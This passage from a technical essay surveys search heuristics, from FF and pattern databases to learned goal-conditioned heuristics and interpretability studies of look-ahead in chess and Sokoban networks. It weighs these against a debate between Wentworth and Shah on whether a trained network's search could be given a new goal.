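$$h_{\text{add}}(s) = \sum_{p \in G} c_s(p).$$

For example, a shopper starts at home. Going to the shop makes "at the shop" true and deletes "at home", and going home does the reverse. Buying bread and buying milk both require being at the shop. The costs are 0 for being at home, 1 for being at the shop, and 2 each for having bread and having milk. Nothing so far depends on a goal. The goal comes in only when the program decides which costs to add:

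| Goal | $h_{\text{add}}$ | Relaxed plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have bread and milk | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Have bread and be at home | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For bread and milk, $h_{\text{add}}$ counts the trip to the shop twice. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) avoids such double counting by building a plan for the relaxed problem and counting its actions. The planner, FF, computes which facts could be true after one step, after two steps and so on, until all the goal facts are present. It then works backwards from the goal, picking an action to produce each required fact. Actions in the relaxed problem don't delete any facts, so these choices can't conflict and FF never has to undo one.

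For bread and milk this gives the correct answer, 3. For bread and being at home, both heuristics are too low, because in the relaxed problem the shopper never stops being at home, so doesn't need to walk back.

FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at a planning competition in 2000, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006) describes a later general planner that uses the same heuristic. Hoffmann and Nebel say that basing design decisions on tests with standard benchmark problems biased FF towards those problems, and that its method exploits a simple structure most of them share. So the heuristic suits certain kinds of environment, but can be used with any goal within them.

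The costs $c_s(p)$ depend only on the actions and the state $s$, so a planner can compute them once from the start and reuse them for any goal. Bonet and Geffner do this in a planner called HSPr, which searches backwards from the goal. Each state in its search is a set of subgoals, and the estimate for that set is a sum of stored costs. HSPr generates states six or seven times faster than their forward planners, which recompute the costs in every new state. (It often took no less time overall. One difficulty is that a backward search can run into impossible situations, such as two blocks resting directly on the same block.)

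The forward planners were slow because they were general. They generated fewer than 1,000 states per second on the 15-puzzle, while a specialised solver generated several hundred thousand per second on the larger 24-puzzle.

### Tables of exact costs to one goal

Many specialised solvers rely on pattern databases, which Culberson and Schaeffer first used on the 15-puzzle, a 4-by-4 frame with 15 numbered tiles and one empty space. To build a pattern database, a program picks a few of the tiles, treats the others as identical, and searches backwards from the goal until it has found every arrangement of the chosen tiles. It stores the number of moves each arrangement needs to reach the goal. The result is an exact value table for a simplified puzzle with one fixed goal.

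In *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, Felner, Korf and Hanan (2004) divide the tiles of a sliding-tile puzzle into groups and build a table for each group that counts only the moves of its own tiles. The values from the tables can therefore be added without overestimating the number of moves needed. They compared these tables with Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its place, using IDA*, a version of A* that needs little memory. They averaged the results over 1,000 random puzzles, which took 52.6 moves to solve on average.

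| Heuristic | Average estimate at the start | States generated | Time | Memory for tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 36.9 | 401 million | 53 s | none |
| Three groups of 5 tiles | 41.6 | 3.1 million | 0.54 s | 3 MB |
| Groups of 7 and 8 tiles | 45.6 | 36,710 | 0.028 s | 577 MB |

An estimate that is higher by nine moves makes the search almost 2,000 times faster.

The difference is even larger for Rubik's Cube. In *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases*, Korf (1997) used one table for the eight corner pieces, with 88 million entries, and two for the edge pieces. The tables took about an hour to build and used 82 megabytes of storage. With them, a complete search to a depth of 18 moves would take less than four weeks, compared with over 250 years using a version of Manhattan distance.

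Korf also conjectured that search time is roughly the number of possible positions divided by the number of table entries, which was correct to within a factor of 1.4 for the cube. Grumser (2022) built nearly a terabyte of tables for the cube and found that the relation still held. Like Jones's results on Hex, this relation describes how much search a given amount of stored computation replaces, and it applies to a single goal.

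Korf treats the hour spent building the tables as amortized over all problems with the same goal. If the goal changes, the program that builds the tables still works, but it generally has to recompute the entries. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the puzzle. The larger 15-puzzle tables have about 577 million entries. Even at 7.5 million entries per second, the speed of the search with Manhattan distance, filling them would take 77 seconds. For a single puzzle with a new goal, it would be better to use Manhattan distance, which takes 53 seconds and needs no table. For Rubik's Cube, an hour of rebuilding is worthwhile even for one problem.

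Symmetry sometimes makes rebuilding unnecessary. If the new goal is a different order of the 15 tiles with the empty space in the same corner, renaming the tiles turns it into the old goal, so the old tables still work. They don't work if the empty space has to end up in the middle, or if the goal specifies only the top row, in which case they count moves for tiles whose positions no longer matter. *Dual Search in Permutation State Spaces* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2006) describes a less obvious symmetry of such puzzles, called duality, that can also let one table serve many goals. But problems in general don't have such symmetries.

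A general planner can also build pattern databases if it can choose the patterns itself. *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning* (Haslum, Bonet and Geffner, 2005) lists choosing good patterns automatically as one of the method's difficulties.

### Landmarks that serve any destination

A table for one goal is of little use on a map, where any place can be the destination. Pattern databases are also less accurate on maps, according to an analysis by Felner, Barer and colleagues (2009) in *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations*. By their formulas, if a table has one entry for every hundred positions, its highest estimate is about two moves below the true maximum for Rubik's Cube, but only a tenth of the true maximum on a flat map.

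Their alternative is to store the true distance from every place to a few landmarks. If $d(a,L)$ is the distance from place $a$ to landmark $L$, then

$$h(a,b) = |d(a,L) - d(b,L)|$$

never overestimates the distance from $a$ to $b$, provided that travel costs the same in both directions. In the corridor, a landmark in cell 0 makes this exact for every start and every goal. One landmark isn't always enough. Suppose three corridors of length 5 meet at a junction, with a landmark at the far end of one. The ends of the other two are both 10 steps from the landmark, so the estimated distance between them is 0, when it is really 10. A second landmark at one of those ends corrects this, because the program uses the highest estimate that any landmark gives.

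The distances to a landmark are a value table for the single goal of reaching that landmark. A few such tables give estimates for every other destination. *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces* (2009) reports that heuristics of this kind made searches 6 to 14 times faster than traditional heuristics did, and gave most of the benefit of storing all distances with less than 1% of the memory. These heuristics assume that the aim is always to reach a place at the lowest cost. If a driver decides to avoid tolls, the costs of the roads change and the stored distances no longer match them.

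### Wentworth and Shah on trained systems

Wentworth and another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, disagreed about which of these heuristics a trained network would resemble. Wentworth had proposed finding a network's search process and giving it a new target. Shah objected that if the network did something like A*, the heuristic would also have to change, because A* heuristics are extremely specific to the setting and the goal.

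Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate heuristics automatically, and that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal. Wentworth's essay *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* gives the example of someone with a full calendar, who should start by looking for a free slot whether the plan is to buy groceries, hold a meeting or see a film. Different problems in one environment share constraints such as physical laws and limited time and money, and Wentworth expects the same few constraints to be the tightest for many goals.

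Shah then imagined two designs. In one, the network formulates subgoals and passes each to a search subroutine. In the other, the whole network is a single search that only ever has one goal. Shah asked why training wouldn't give that single search heuristics specific to its goal, since they would make the search more efficient.

Wentworth had the search subroutine in mind, and expected it to develop because search on subproblems is so useful. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle may include a route to Sacramento, and a subroutine that accepts any destination can find both. Shah found this design plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but expected real systems to be tuned to their training domains and to rely less on search.

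The planning programs show that Wentworth's kind of heuristic exists and can work well. But Shah asks what training would favour, and the 15-puzzle suggests it would favour goal-specific heuristics. Tables for one goal made the search almost 2,000 times faster than a formula that works for every arrangement of the tiles. If training rewards performance on one goal, and the network has room for something like those tables, it will probably learn them.

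Wentworth argues that training favours compact solutions, and Manhattan distance is more compact than 577 megabytes of tables. But Wentworth assumes that the system meets a wide variety of problems in training. A network trained on many goals may well learn a more general heuristic, and the next section covers attempts to do this. One commenter also doubts that training favours compact solutions, because the usual methods favour small weights, which may not be the same as short descriptions.

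A general method for producing heuristics helps a system change its goal only if the system can run that method. A pattern-database solver that includes the code for filling its tables can refill them for a new goal. AlphaZero's evaluations also come from a general method, self-play training, but the trained network contains only the result.

In chess, "material is good" fits Wentworth's description. Extra pieces help a player whether they want to win or hold a draw. When Tomašev and colleagues made stalemate a win, the queen kept most of its value. Material helps with many goals because pieces restrict the opponent, and most goals are easier to reach when the opponent has few options. The rule is only partly right in selfmate, because White must leave Black enough material to give checkmate. For a player who wants to lose all their pieces, extra material is bad.

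Counting material is a crude guide, and strong programs make much finer judgements. The Hex networks lost every game when the win condition was inverted, although much of what they had learned was useful in further training. Knowledge of the board and rough rules like counting material probably depend mainly on the environment, as Wentworth says, but the precise evaluations that make a program strong seem to depend much more on the goal.

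Shah's single search might still need a general heuristic if it works backwards. HSPr starts from one final goal, but each step back produces a new set of subgoals, and its heuristic has to give estimates for all of them. AlphaZero searches forwards and estimates the same thing in every position, how likely the player is to win. It never searches for a way to achieve a subgoal such as capturing the queen, so Wentworth's argument from subproblems gives little reason to expect a goal-independent heuristic there.

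## Learned heuristics that work across goals

Learned heuristics for planning differ in how much can change before someone has to train them again. Some work only for new starting states. Others also accept new goals, or larger problems with more objects, and a few work in domains that they never trained on. (A domain is a family of problems with the same kinds of facts and actions, such as all problems about stacking blocks.)

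### One network for one goal

The narrowest of these heuristics are the closest to AlphaZero's evaluation. In *Neural Network Heuristics for Classical Planning*, Ferber, Helmert and Hoffmann (2020) trained networks to estimate the distance to one fixed goal from the states of one problem. They point out that the rules and objective of Go never change, so it is worth using enormous computation on a single value function, whereas planners usually have to handle many different problems.

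For each of 60 problems, researchers took random walks from the starting state, used a search with the FF heuristic to find plans from the states where the walks ended, and trained networks on those plans. Producing this data took up to 400 hours of processor time per problem. From new starting states, a search with the networks solved 92.2% of the problems, compared with 91.6% for FF itself. The networks took longer to evaluate a state but often guided the search better. In one domain, Depots, the median search expanded 182 states with a network and 47,731 with FF. In the sliding-tile puzzle, however, the search with the networks solved nothing, because some of the FF plans used for training were more than 2,500 moves long and greatly overstated the distance to the goal.

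Unlike FF, these networks have no goal input, so every new goal requires new data and a new network. Ferber and colleagues say that adding the goal as an input is simple in principle, but that full generality would require massively more training data.

DeepCubeA, a program for Rubik's Cube and similar puzzles, learns without another planner's solutions. Agostinelli, in *Opportunities and Challenges for Domain-Independent Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes how it makes training positions by taking moves backwards from the goal. It then repeatedly adjusts the heuristic towards

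$$h(s) \leftarrow \min_a \bigl(c(s,a) + h(s')\bigr),$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the move and $h$ is 0 at the goal. With a version of A*, it solved every test position in seven puzzles. But the goal determines both where the backward moves start and where the heuristic is 0, so a new goal means training again.

### Making the goal an input

A successor, DeepCubeA$_g$, learns $h(s,G)$, the distance from state $s$ to the nearest state that satisfies goal $G$. Universal value functions have the same form. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal (2024) produce its training problems by taking a random walk from a random start. They describe the final state as a list of facts, such as the colour at each of the cube's 54 sticker positions, then delete some at random and use the rest as the goal. If ten stickers remain, every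 cube with those ten colours in the right places counts as solved, and at least one such cube is reachable because the walk ended there.

For the Rubik's Cube, the network receives the goal as a second set of 54 stickers, with a special value for those that don't matter. In tests with random goals and a limit of 200 seconds, it solved 99.4% of Rubik's Cube problems and 99.6% of problems in the 24-puzzle, a 5-by-5 sliding-tile puzzle. The general planner Fast Downward solved 34% and 26% with the best heuristic tested for each puzzle. DeepCubeA was left out because it would have needed more than a day of training for each of the 500 goals.

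Agostinelli and colleagues also let users describe a goal as a short logic program, such as every face of the cube showing a cross in the colour of its centre. A solver turns the description into a list of required stickers, and the search looks for a path to a cube that matches. If the search fails, the solver proposes another list. Reaching the crosses took 13.1 moves on average, compared with 24.4 for the ordinary solved cube. Since a solved cube also has a cross on every face, the heuristic evidently guided the search to nearer solutions instead of the most familiar one.

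Harder descriptions took longer. A pattern with "cups" on four faces required an average of 42.5 proposed lists and 374 seconds of search, perhaps because many of the lists described impossible cubes. In Sokoban, the program pushed four boxes together into a larger square from 88% of starting positions. In the failures that Agostinelli and colleagues show, there was too little room to form the square.

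No one retrained the network for any of these goals, and its training used no information about them, so it clearly passes the retargeting test within a single puzzle. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) describes later software that extends the approach to other kinds of problem. In DeepXube, a goal can be a set of properties that a molecule should have, even if no known molecule has them.

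### Graph networks

A network whose input has 54 places for stickers can't take a larger Rubik's cube. Graph networks avoid this limit by representing a problem, including its goal, as a collection of objects or facts with links between them.

An early example is STRIPS-HGN, from *Learning Domain-Independent Planning Heuristics with Hypergraph Networks* (2019). It builds its graph from a relaxed problem that ignores what actions delete. The heuristics it learned carried over to new goals, new sets of objects and even unfamiliar domains. They needed about as few expansions as several handmade heuristics, but took more computing time. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (2023) points out that a graph without deletions can't represent the information needed for exact costs, and proposes alternative graphs. The resulting line of work, called GOOSE, learns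 from small problems to solve much larger ones, as Chen, Hao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Graph Learning for Planning*.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, use a relational graph network, which estimates the value of each available action. Take three blocks in a tower, with block 3 on block 2 and block 2 on block 1. The goal is to have block 1 on block 2, and the only legal action is to lift block 3. The network evaluates this action as follows:

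1. It takes a list of the facts that are true now, such as "block 3 is on block 2", together with the goal fact, "block 1 is on block 2". (A goal fact needs a different label from a true one, or an unmet goal would look like a goal already achieved.) The action becomes an extra object, linked to blocks 3 and 2.
2. Every object starts with the same vector of 32 zeros.
3. For each fact, a small network takes the vectors of the objects in it and produces a message for each of them. All "on" facts share one such network. The message depends on an object's place in the fact, so the upper and lower blocks get different ones.
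4. Each object $o$ combines its messages into a single vector $m_o$, and another small network $U$ updates the object's own vector: $X_{i+1}(o) = X_i(o) + U(X_i(o), m_o)$.
5. After several rounds of steps 3 and 4, a final network takes the action's vector and a summary of all the vectors, and outputs $Q(s,a)$.

After one round, block 1's vector can reflect that a block is on top of it now and that the goal is for it to be on top of a block. Later rounds bring in information from objects further along the chain of facts. Changing the goal to block 3 on block 1 changes one entry in the list and none of the weights. Adding blocks only makes the list longer, because the weights belong to kinds of facts, not individual blocks.

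Hesse (2025) explains in *On Limits of GNNs for Planning in Pushworld* that these graph neural networks can express no more than a logic with two variables and counting. They can therefore fail to distinguish two situations that differ only in a more complicated relation among objects.

### Training inside weighted A*

Aichmüller and colleagues train their network on problems that it helps to solve. Weighted A* is a version of A* that gives the heuristic more weight than the cost already paid. Here every step has a reward of $-1$, and the search repeatedly takes the state and action with the highest

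$$f(s,a) = g(s) + 2\,Q(s,a),$$

where $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken so far. At first $Q$ is uninformative and the search solves only easy problems. When it reaches a goal, each action on the path gets a lower bound $B$ on its true value, equal to minus the number of steps that were left. Training then moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$y = \max\bigl(B,\; -1 + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

If the search reached the goal in six steps from some action, and the network's estimates for the next state imply nine steps, the target is $-6$. If they imply five, the target is $-5$, since a shorter route may exist. Dead ends get a fixed penalty. The improved network guides the next search, and the program concentrates on problems it can solve but not yet efficiently.

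The main benchmark was the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has ten domains with 90 test problems each. The test problems are much larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, training used at most 29 blocks and the largest test problem has 488. The network solved all 90 Blocksworld test problems without search, by taking the action with the highest $Q$ in each state. The table gives the share of problems solved in six of the domains. LAMA is a classical planner that works in any domain, and the last column shows results for the same network architecture trained with AlphaZero's kind of tree search, then used without search.

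| Domain | Network, no search | Network with weighted A* | LAMA | AlphaZero-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% | 31% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% | 73% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% | 0% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% | 0% |
| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% | 0% |

Adding search often made the results worse, for two reasons. First, large problems have so many possible actions (over 46 million in the starting state of one test problem) that the search ran out of its budget of 10,000 expansions or one hour. Second, the network ranked the actions within a state much better than it compared distant states. Choosing the next action needs only the ranking, but weighted A* has to compare states from across its search. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the poor results in Rovers and Satellite to the network's limited expressive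 power.

The training loop also cannot learn until it solves its first problem. On the 24-puzzle, it found no solutions in training and solved none of the test problems. DeepCubeA$_g$ avoids this because some of its training problems come from short random walks, which makes them easy.

The Blocksworld results are good evidence that one set of weights can serve many goals, but the test problems change the starting state, the goal and the number of objects together, so none of them tests an unusual goal in an otherwise familiar problem. The problems also have to use kinds of facts that appeared in training. Aichmüller and colleagues had to leave out five test puzzles from PushWorld, a puzzle game about pushing oddly shaped objects, because they involved a new kind of fact.

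### Heuristics written as code

A language model can write a heuristic as an ordinary program that takes the goal as an input. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, give a model the definition of a domain, two sample problems and two heuristics for other domains, and ask for a Python function. They do this 25 times per domain, try each function on the training problems, and keep the one that solves the most. They then use that function for every problem in the domain, whatever its goal.

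For Blocksworld, the chosen function adds 1 for each misplaced block in the goal, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the three-block example, block 1 is misplaced under two others, so the estimate is 5, while the true cost is 6. If the goal is instead to have block 3 on block 1, the true cost is still 6, but the estimate falls to 1 because the function doesn't count the block that is in the way on top of block 1. The estimate adjusts to the new goal immediately, but it is much less accurate for that goal.

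Corrêa and colleagues tested the functions on 720 problems from eight domains in the same competition. A simple Python planner solved 373 with functions written by the model DeepSeek R1 and 243 with FF. A much faster C++ planner solved 324 with its best handmade heuristic and 371 with a learned heuristic from *Return to Tradition* (2024), which combines graph features with older machine-learning methods. The DeepSeek functions cost about 77 cents per domain. They did badly in Floortile, where they solved 4 problems and FF solved 10.

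Other systems use the language model at different levels of generality. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the method in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) writes new heuristics for each problem, so its costs grow with the number of problems. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) has a language model write a program that chooses patterns for pattern databases. The planner then builds new tables for each problem and its goal. The resulting heuristics never overestimate, and in five of seven domains they matched or beat those from the best systematic way of choosing patterns. This method amortizes the choice of patterns but calculates the goal-specific values only once the goal is known.

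In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite heuristics that must work in any domain. They scored the programs on ten domains and tested the results on eight others. The best program solved more problems than any handmade heuristic in the comparison. Starting from a heuristic that gives no guidance worked better than starting from the FF heuristic, apparently because it produced more varied programs.

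### Game models written as code

A program may need new rules as well as a new evaluation to play a new game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of a game and records of five games played with random moves. The model wrote Python code for the legal moves, their effects, the rewards and the end of the game. Automatic tests compared the code with the records, and the model corrected the errors they found. A Monte Carlo tree search then used the code to play the game, running 1,000 simulations per move.

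The study used ten games, four of them invented for it. In nine of the ten, this program matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, the program played about as well as the same search using the true rules. The code-writing step failed mainly on gin rummy, where the code still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong after 500 calls to the language model.

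By default, the search evaluated a new position by playing ten random games from it and scoring them with the code's reward function. Reversing the win condition in that function would change the evaluations immediately, because they don't depend on training on the old objective. Random games give only rough estimates, and Lehrach and colleagues also had the model write value functions for the search to use instead. These clearly helped in a bargaining game but made no difference in most other games. They would need rewriting for a new objective, but that takes a few calls to a language model rather than training on millions of games.

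The objective in the code can itself be wrong. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) argues that a model can predict randomly played games accurately and still not be good enough for strong play, and tests this with rules that rarely apply. The code could easily get an unusual way of winning wrong, because such a win might never occur in five random games.

### What a variable goal costs

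These systems amortize a lot of planning, yet many accept a new goal without retraining, so amortization doesn't have to cause entanglement. In DeepCubeA$_g$ and the graph networks, training varies the goal, so a heuristic that ignored the goal input would score badly. This partly answers Shah's question about what training favours, because goal-specific heuristics lose their advantage when the goal keeps changing.

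Agostinelli's comparison of DeepCubeA with DeepCubeA$_g$ on each puzzle's standard goal provides the clearest measurements of the performance lost by making a heuristic work across goals. Both systems solved every test position within the time limit.

| Puzzle | Heuristic | Shortest possible solutions | Average moves | Time | Positions generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | One goal | 60.3% | 21.50 | 24.2 s | 6.6 million |
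| Rubik's Cube | Any goal | 35.0% | 22.03 | 42.0 s | 2.4 million |
| 15-puzzle | One goal | 99.4% | 52.03 | 10.3 s | 3.9 million |
| 15-puzzle | Any goal | 100% | 52.02 | 2.6 s | 0.2 million |
| 24-puzzle | One goal | 97.0% | 89.49 | 19.3 s | 6.4 million |
| 24-puzzle | Any goal | 55.2% | 90.47 | 5.2 s | 0.3 million |

On the cube and the 24-puzzle, the general heuristic found a shortest solution far less often, but its solutions were on average only about half a move longer for the cube and one move longer for the 24-puzzle. Some of that loss may come from the search rather than the heuristic, since the search for the 24-puzzle generated 19 times fewer positions. The general networks also trained on more examples than DeepCubeA, roughly four times as many for the cube and eight times as many for the 24-puzzle.

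Pattern databases, which are tables built for a single goal, do better still on the smaller puzzles. They solve the 15-puzzle in 0.002 seconds, over a thousand times faster than the general network DeepCubeA$_g$, and always with the fewest moves. On the 24-puzzle they take 4,240 seconds. DeepCubeA$_g$ is hundreds of times faster there, though its solutions can be slightly longer.

Generalising over domains also makes learned heuristics less effective. STRIPS-HGN planned less well in an unfamiliar domain than networks trained on that domain. FF, which needs no training, beat Aichmüller and colleagues' network in some domains when both guided the same search. In Satellite, for example, FF solved 67% of the problems and the network solved 33%.

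The goal is unusually easy to vary in puzzles, because any position that a random walk reaches can serve as a goal and the update for $h(s,G)$ requires only the rules of the puzzle. In a two-player game, the value of a position also depends on an opponent playing for the opposite result. Training a chess network that takes the win condition as an input would therefore require games in which both sides play well under each kind of win condition, much as KataGo's training games used many values of komi.

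## Look-ahead found inside trained networks

In the planners covered so far, programmers wrote the search, and training supplied the estimates that guide it. Wentworth and Shah disagreed about search that develops inside the network during training, which is harder to inspect. Researchers have found look-ahead inside networks trained to play chess and Sokoban. A network that looks ahead must somehow separate good future moves from bad ones, so these networks are a natural place to look for an objective that someone could replace.

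### Future moves in Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero's network normally guides a search algorithm. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search, choosing each move in a single pass. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information between squares.

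They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker Leela network doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough for these. Each puzzle has one best line, which begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's second move. Three kinds of evidence indicate that the network works out the second move before it chooses the first:

- **Patching.** They altered a detail of the position, such as the location of one piece, and ran the network on the result. They then copied the activity on a single square from that run into a run on the original position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the second move lands lowered the odds of the right first move by as much as a drop from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, no other square came close.
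- **Attention.** One attention head carries information from the second move's landing square back to the first move's. A single number controls this link. Setting it to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in over 10% of puzzles, far more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. Other heads follow the way that knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles with longer lines, blocking the heads for the relevant piece from using the second move's landing square had an effect this large 60% of the time.
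- **Probing.** A simple probe read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, measured by the landing square. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached 15%.

None of these results locates an objective in the network. The puzzles all test good play under the ordinary rules, and the network solves them, so the moves the probe finds serve the old objective. The probe identifies the move but not what makes it good. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several.

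*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines and to alternative lines. Probes could still detect the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, though with low accuracy. In the 609 puzzles used to study alternative lines, altering the squares relevant to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network compares alternative lines, which requires some way of rating them.

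The rating may be spread over the same components that represent the moves. Cruz found that some attention heads behave differently when the line soon ends in checkmate, a hint that the win condition affects the parts that do the looking ahead. (It is only a hint, because mating lines may differ from other lines in more than how they end.)

### Right moves that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the same network often finds the right move in an earlier layer and then plays another. They read off a choice of move after each layer by skipping the layers that follow. Skipping only the last layer lowers the network's rating from 2,268 to 1,670, so that layer usually improves the choice. But in 8,648 hard puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer finds the solution and the complete network doesn't.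 In 87.3% of these the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests and found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. It is less certain how often the earlier layers needed look-ahead to find the solution. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the attention link described above removed that move from first place in 29.9%. Cutting a back-up link as well raised this to 44.4%. These figures are lower bounds because the information can take other routes.

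Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. They scored the moves favoured by each layer using Stockfish 8's handwritten measures of king safety and threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this causes the forgetting, they added a vector to the activity at layer 13 that reduces the weight on the opponent's threats. They computed the vector from ordinary games and chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Adding the vector recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. It also raised the share of puzzles solved in the general set from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

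Puzzles reward bold moves, so any push towards boldness should help somewhat. With the vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and these solutions can't have been found by an earlier layer and then discarded. Sandmann and colleagues found that a bias towards captures, checks and sacrifices explained only part of their vectors' effect.

Safe play is a rule of thumb that usually helps to win, not a rival objective, and training put it into the same weights as the look-ahead. The steering experiment shows that the two can be separated to a limited extent, since an experimenter can reduce this rule's influence while the network still finds good moves. However, most of the recovered moves were winning moves that the network had already found, whereas a new objective would require it to find different ones. Even if an engineer managed to redirect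 the look-ahead, the last layer might discard the result.

### What outside search adds

In forgotten puzzles, neither of the network's outputs indicates the win before a move is made. The network chooses the wrong move, and its value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%. The value output changes when the network is given the position after a move as a new input. For the position after the right move, the average winning chance rises to 75.6%, and in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles the value output rates this position above the one after the move the network chose.

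An outside search supplies the missing step by running the network on the positions that follow. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search Leela needs to play the right first move in forgotten puzzles. They also tried taking the move probabilities from the layer before the last, with the value output unchanged:

| Positions searched | Probabilities from the last layer | Probabilities from the layer before |
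|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero is true by definition, since the network alone fails these puzzles. The last layer makes the search less efficient on them, but it helps on puzzles that the complete network solves. With no search beyond the first position, the second-to-last layer solves only 76.7% of those.

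On forgotten puzzles, the search that produces Leela's training targets gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right move. The failures are therefore part of the amortization gap, and direct search corrects them.

That correction depends on an evaluation that suits the objective. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the training search did not favour the right move, mostly because the value output rated the resulting position as losing and the search gave the move few visits. Under the ordinary rules, such errors affect 0.6% of these puzzles. They could be far more common if the objective changed but the value output did not.

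### How Sokoban networks build plans

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto marked target squares and can't pull them. The network in these studies has three layers that run three times before each action, and its memory carries over from one step to the next. It learned from rewards alone, without a built-in search or world model. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) found a plan inside it that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that it sometimes paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

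*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions form routes that grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network runs. If two boxes have routes to the same target, the network often redirects one of them.

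Bush and colleagues changed the arrows and showed that this affects the agent's behaviour. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. At the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The edits supply part of the route but don't change the goal, which is still to get the boxes onto targets.

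The network can also replan. When Bush and colleagues added a wall partway through a level to block an obvious route, the network formed another. It formed routes even on boards without an agent, where it could not act. The researchers infer that its search has an implicit goal of connecting boxes to targets. However, adding the wall changed only the environment, not the goal.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold routes. A high number on a square in a channel for "right", for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels carry over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The network builds a route as follows:

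1. Small filters detect the boxes and targets in the image and place positive numbers on squares near them.
2. Other filters extend these beginnings one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative numbers. These spread back along a route that runs into a wall and erase it, so that an alternative can develop.
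4. Where routes for different directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the others.

The value of reaching a target enters in the first step, because each target gives the routes that end there a positive starting number. As the numbers spread backwards, they come to resemble action-values, which rate a push by what it leads to. Taufeeque and colleagues make this comparison but point out that the numbers don't fall as a route gets longer, even though the agent was penalized 0.1 for every step in training.

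The network usually chooses short routes because its filters complete them sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one of 13 squares and the other of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, but when that route had three squares left, it chose the shorter one. They changed the network's starting state but not the reward.

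The parts of the objective are therefore separate from planning to different degrees. The target positions come from the image and vary from level to level, so moving the targets in the image changes where the network sends the boxes. The rule that boxes belong on targets is in the filter weights. The routes contain no separate number for the step penalty, which takes effect through how fast the routes grow. An objective that favored long routes would therefore require changing how the network plans.

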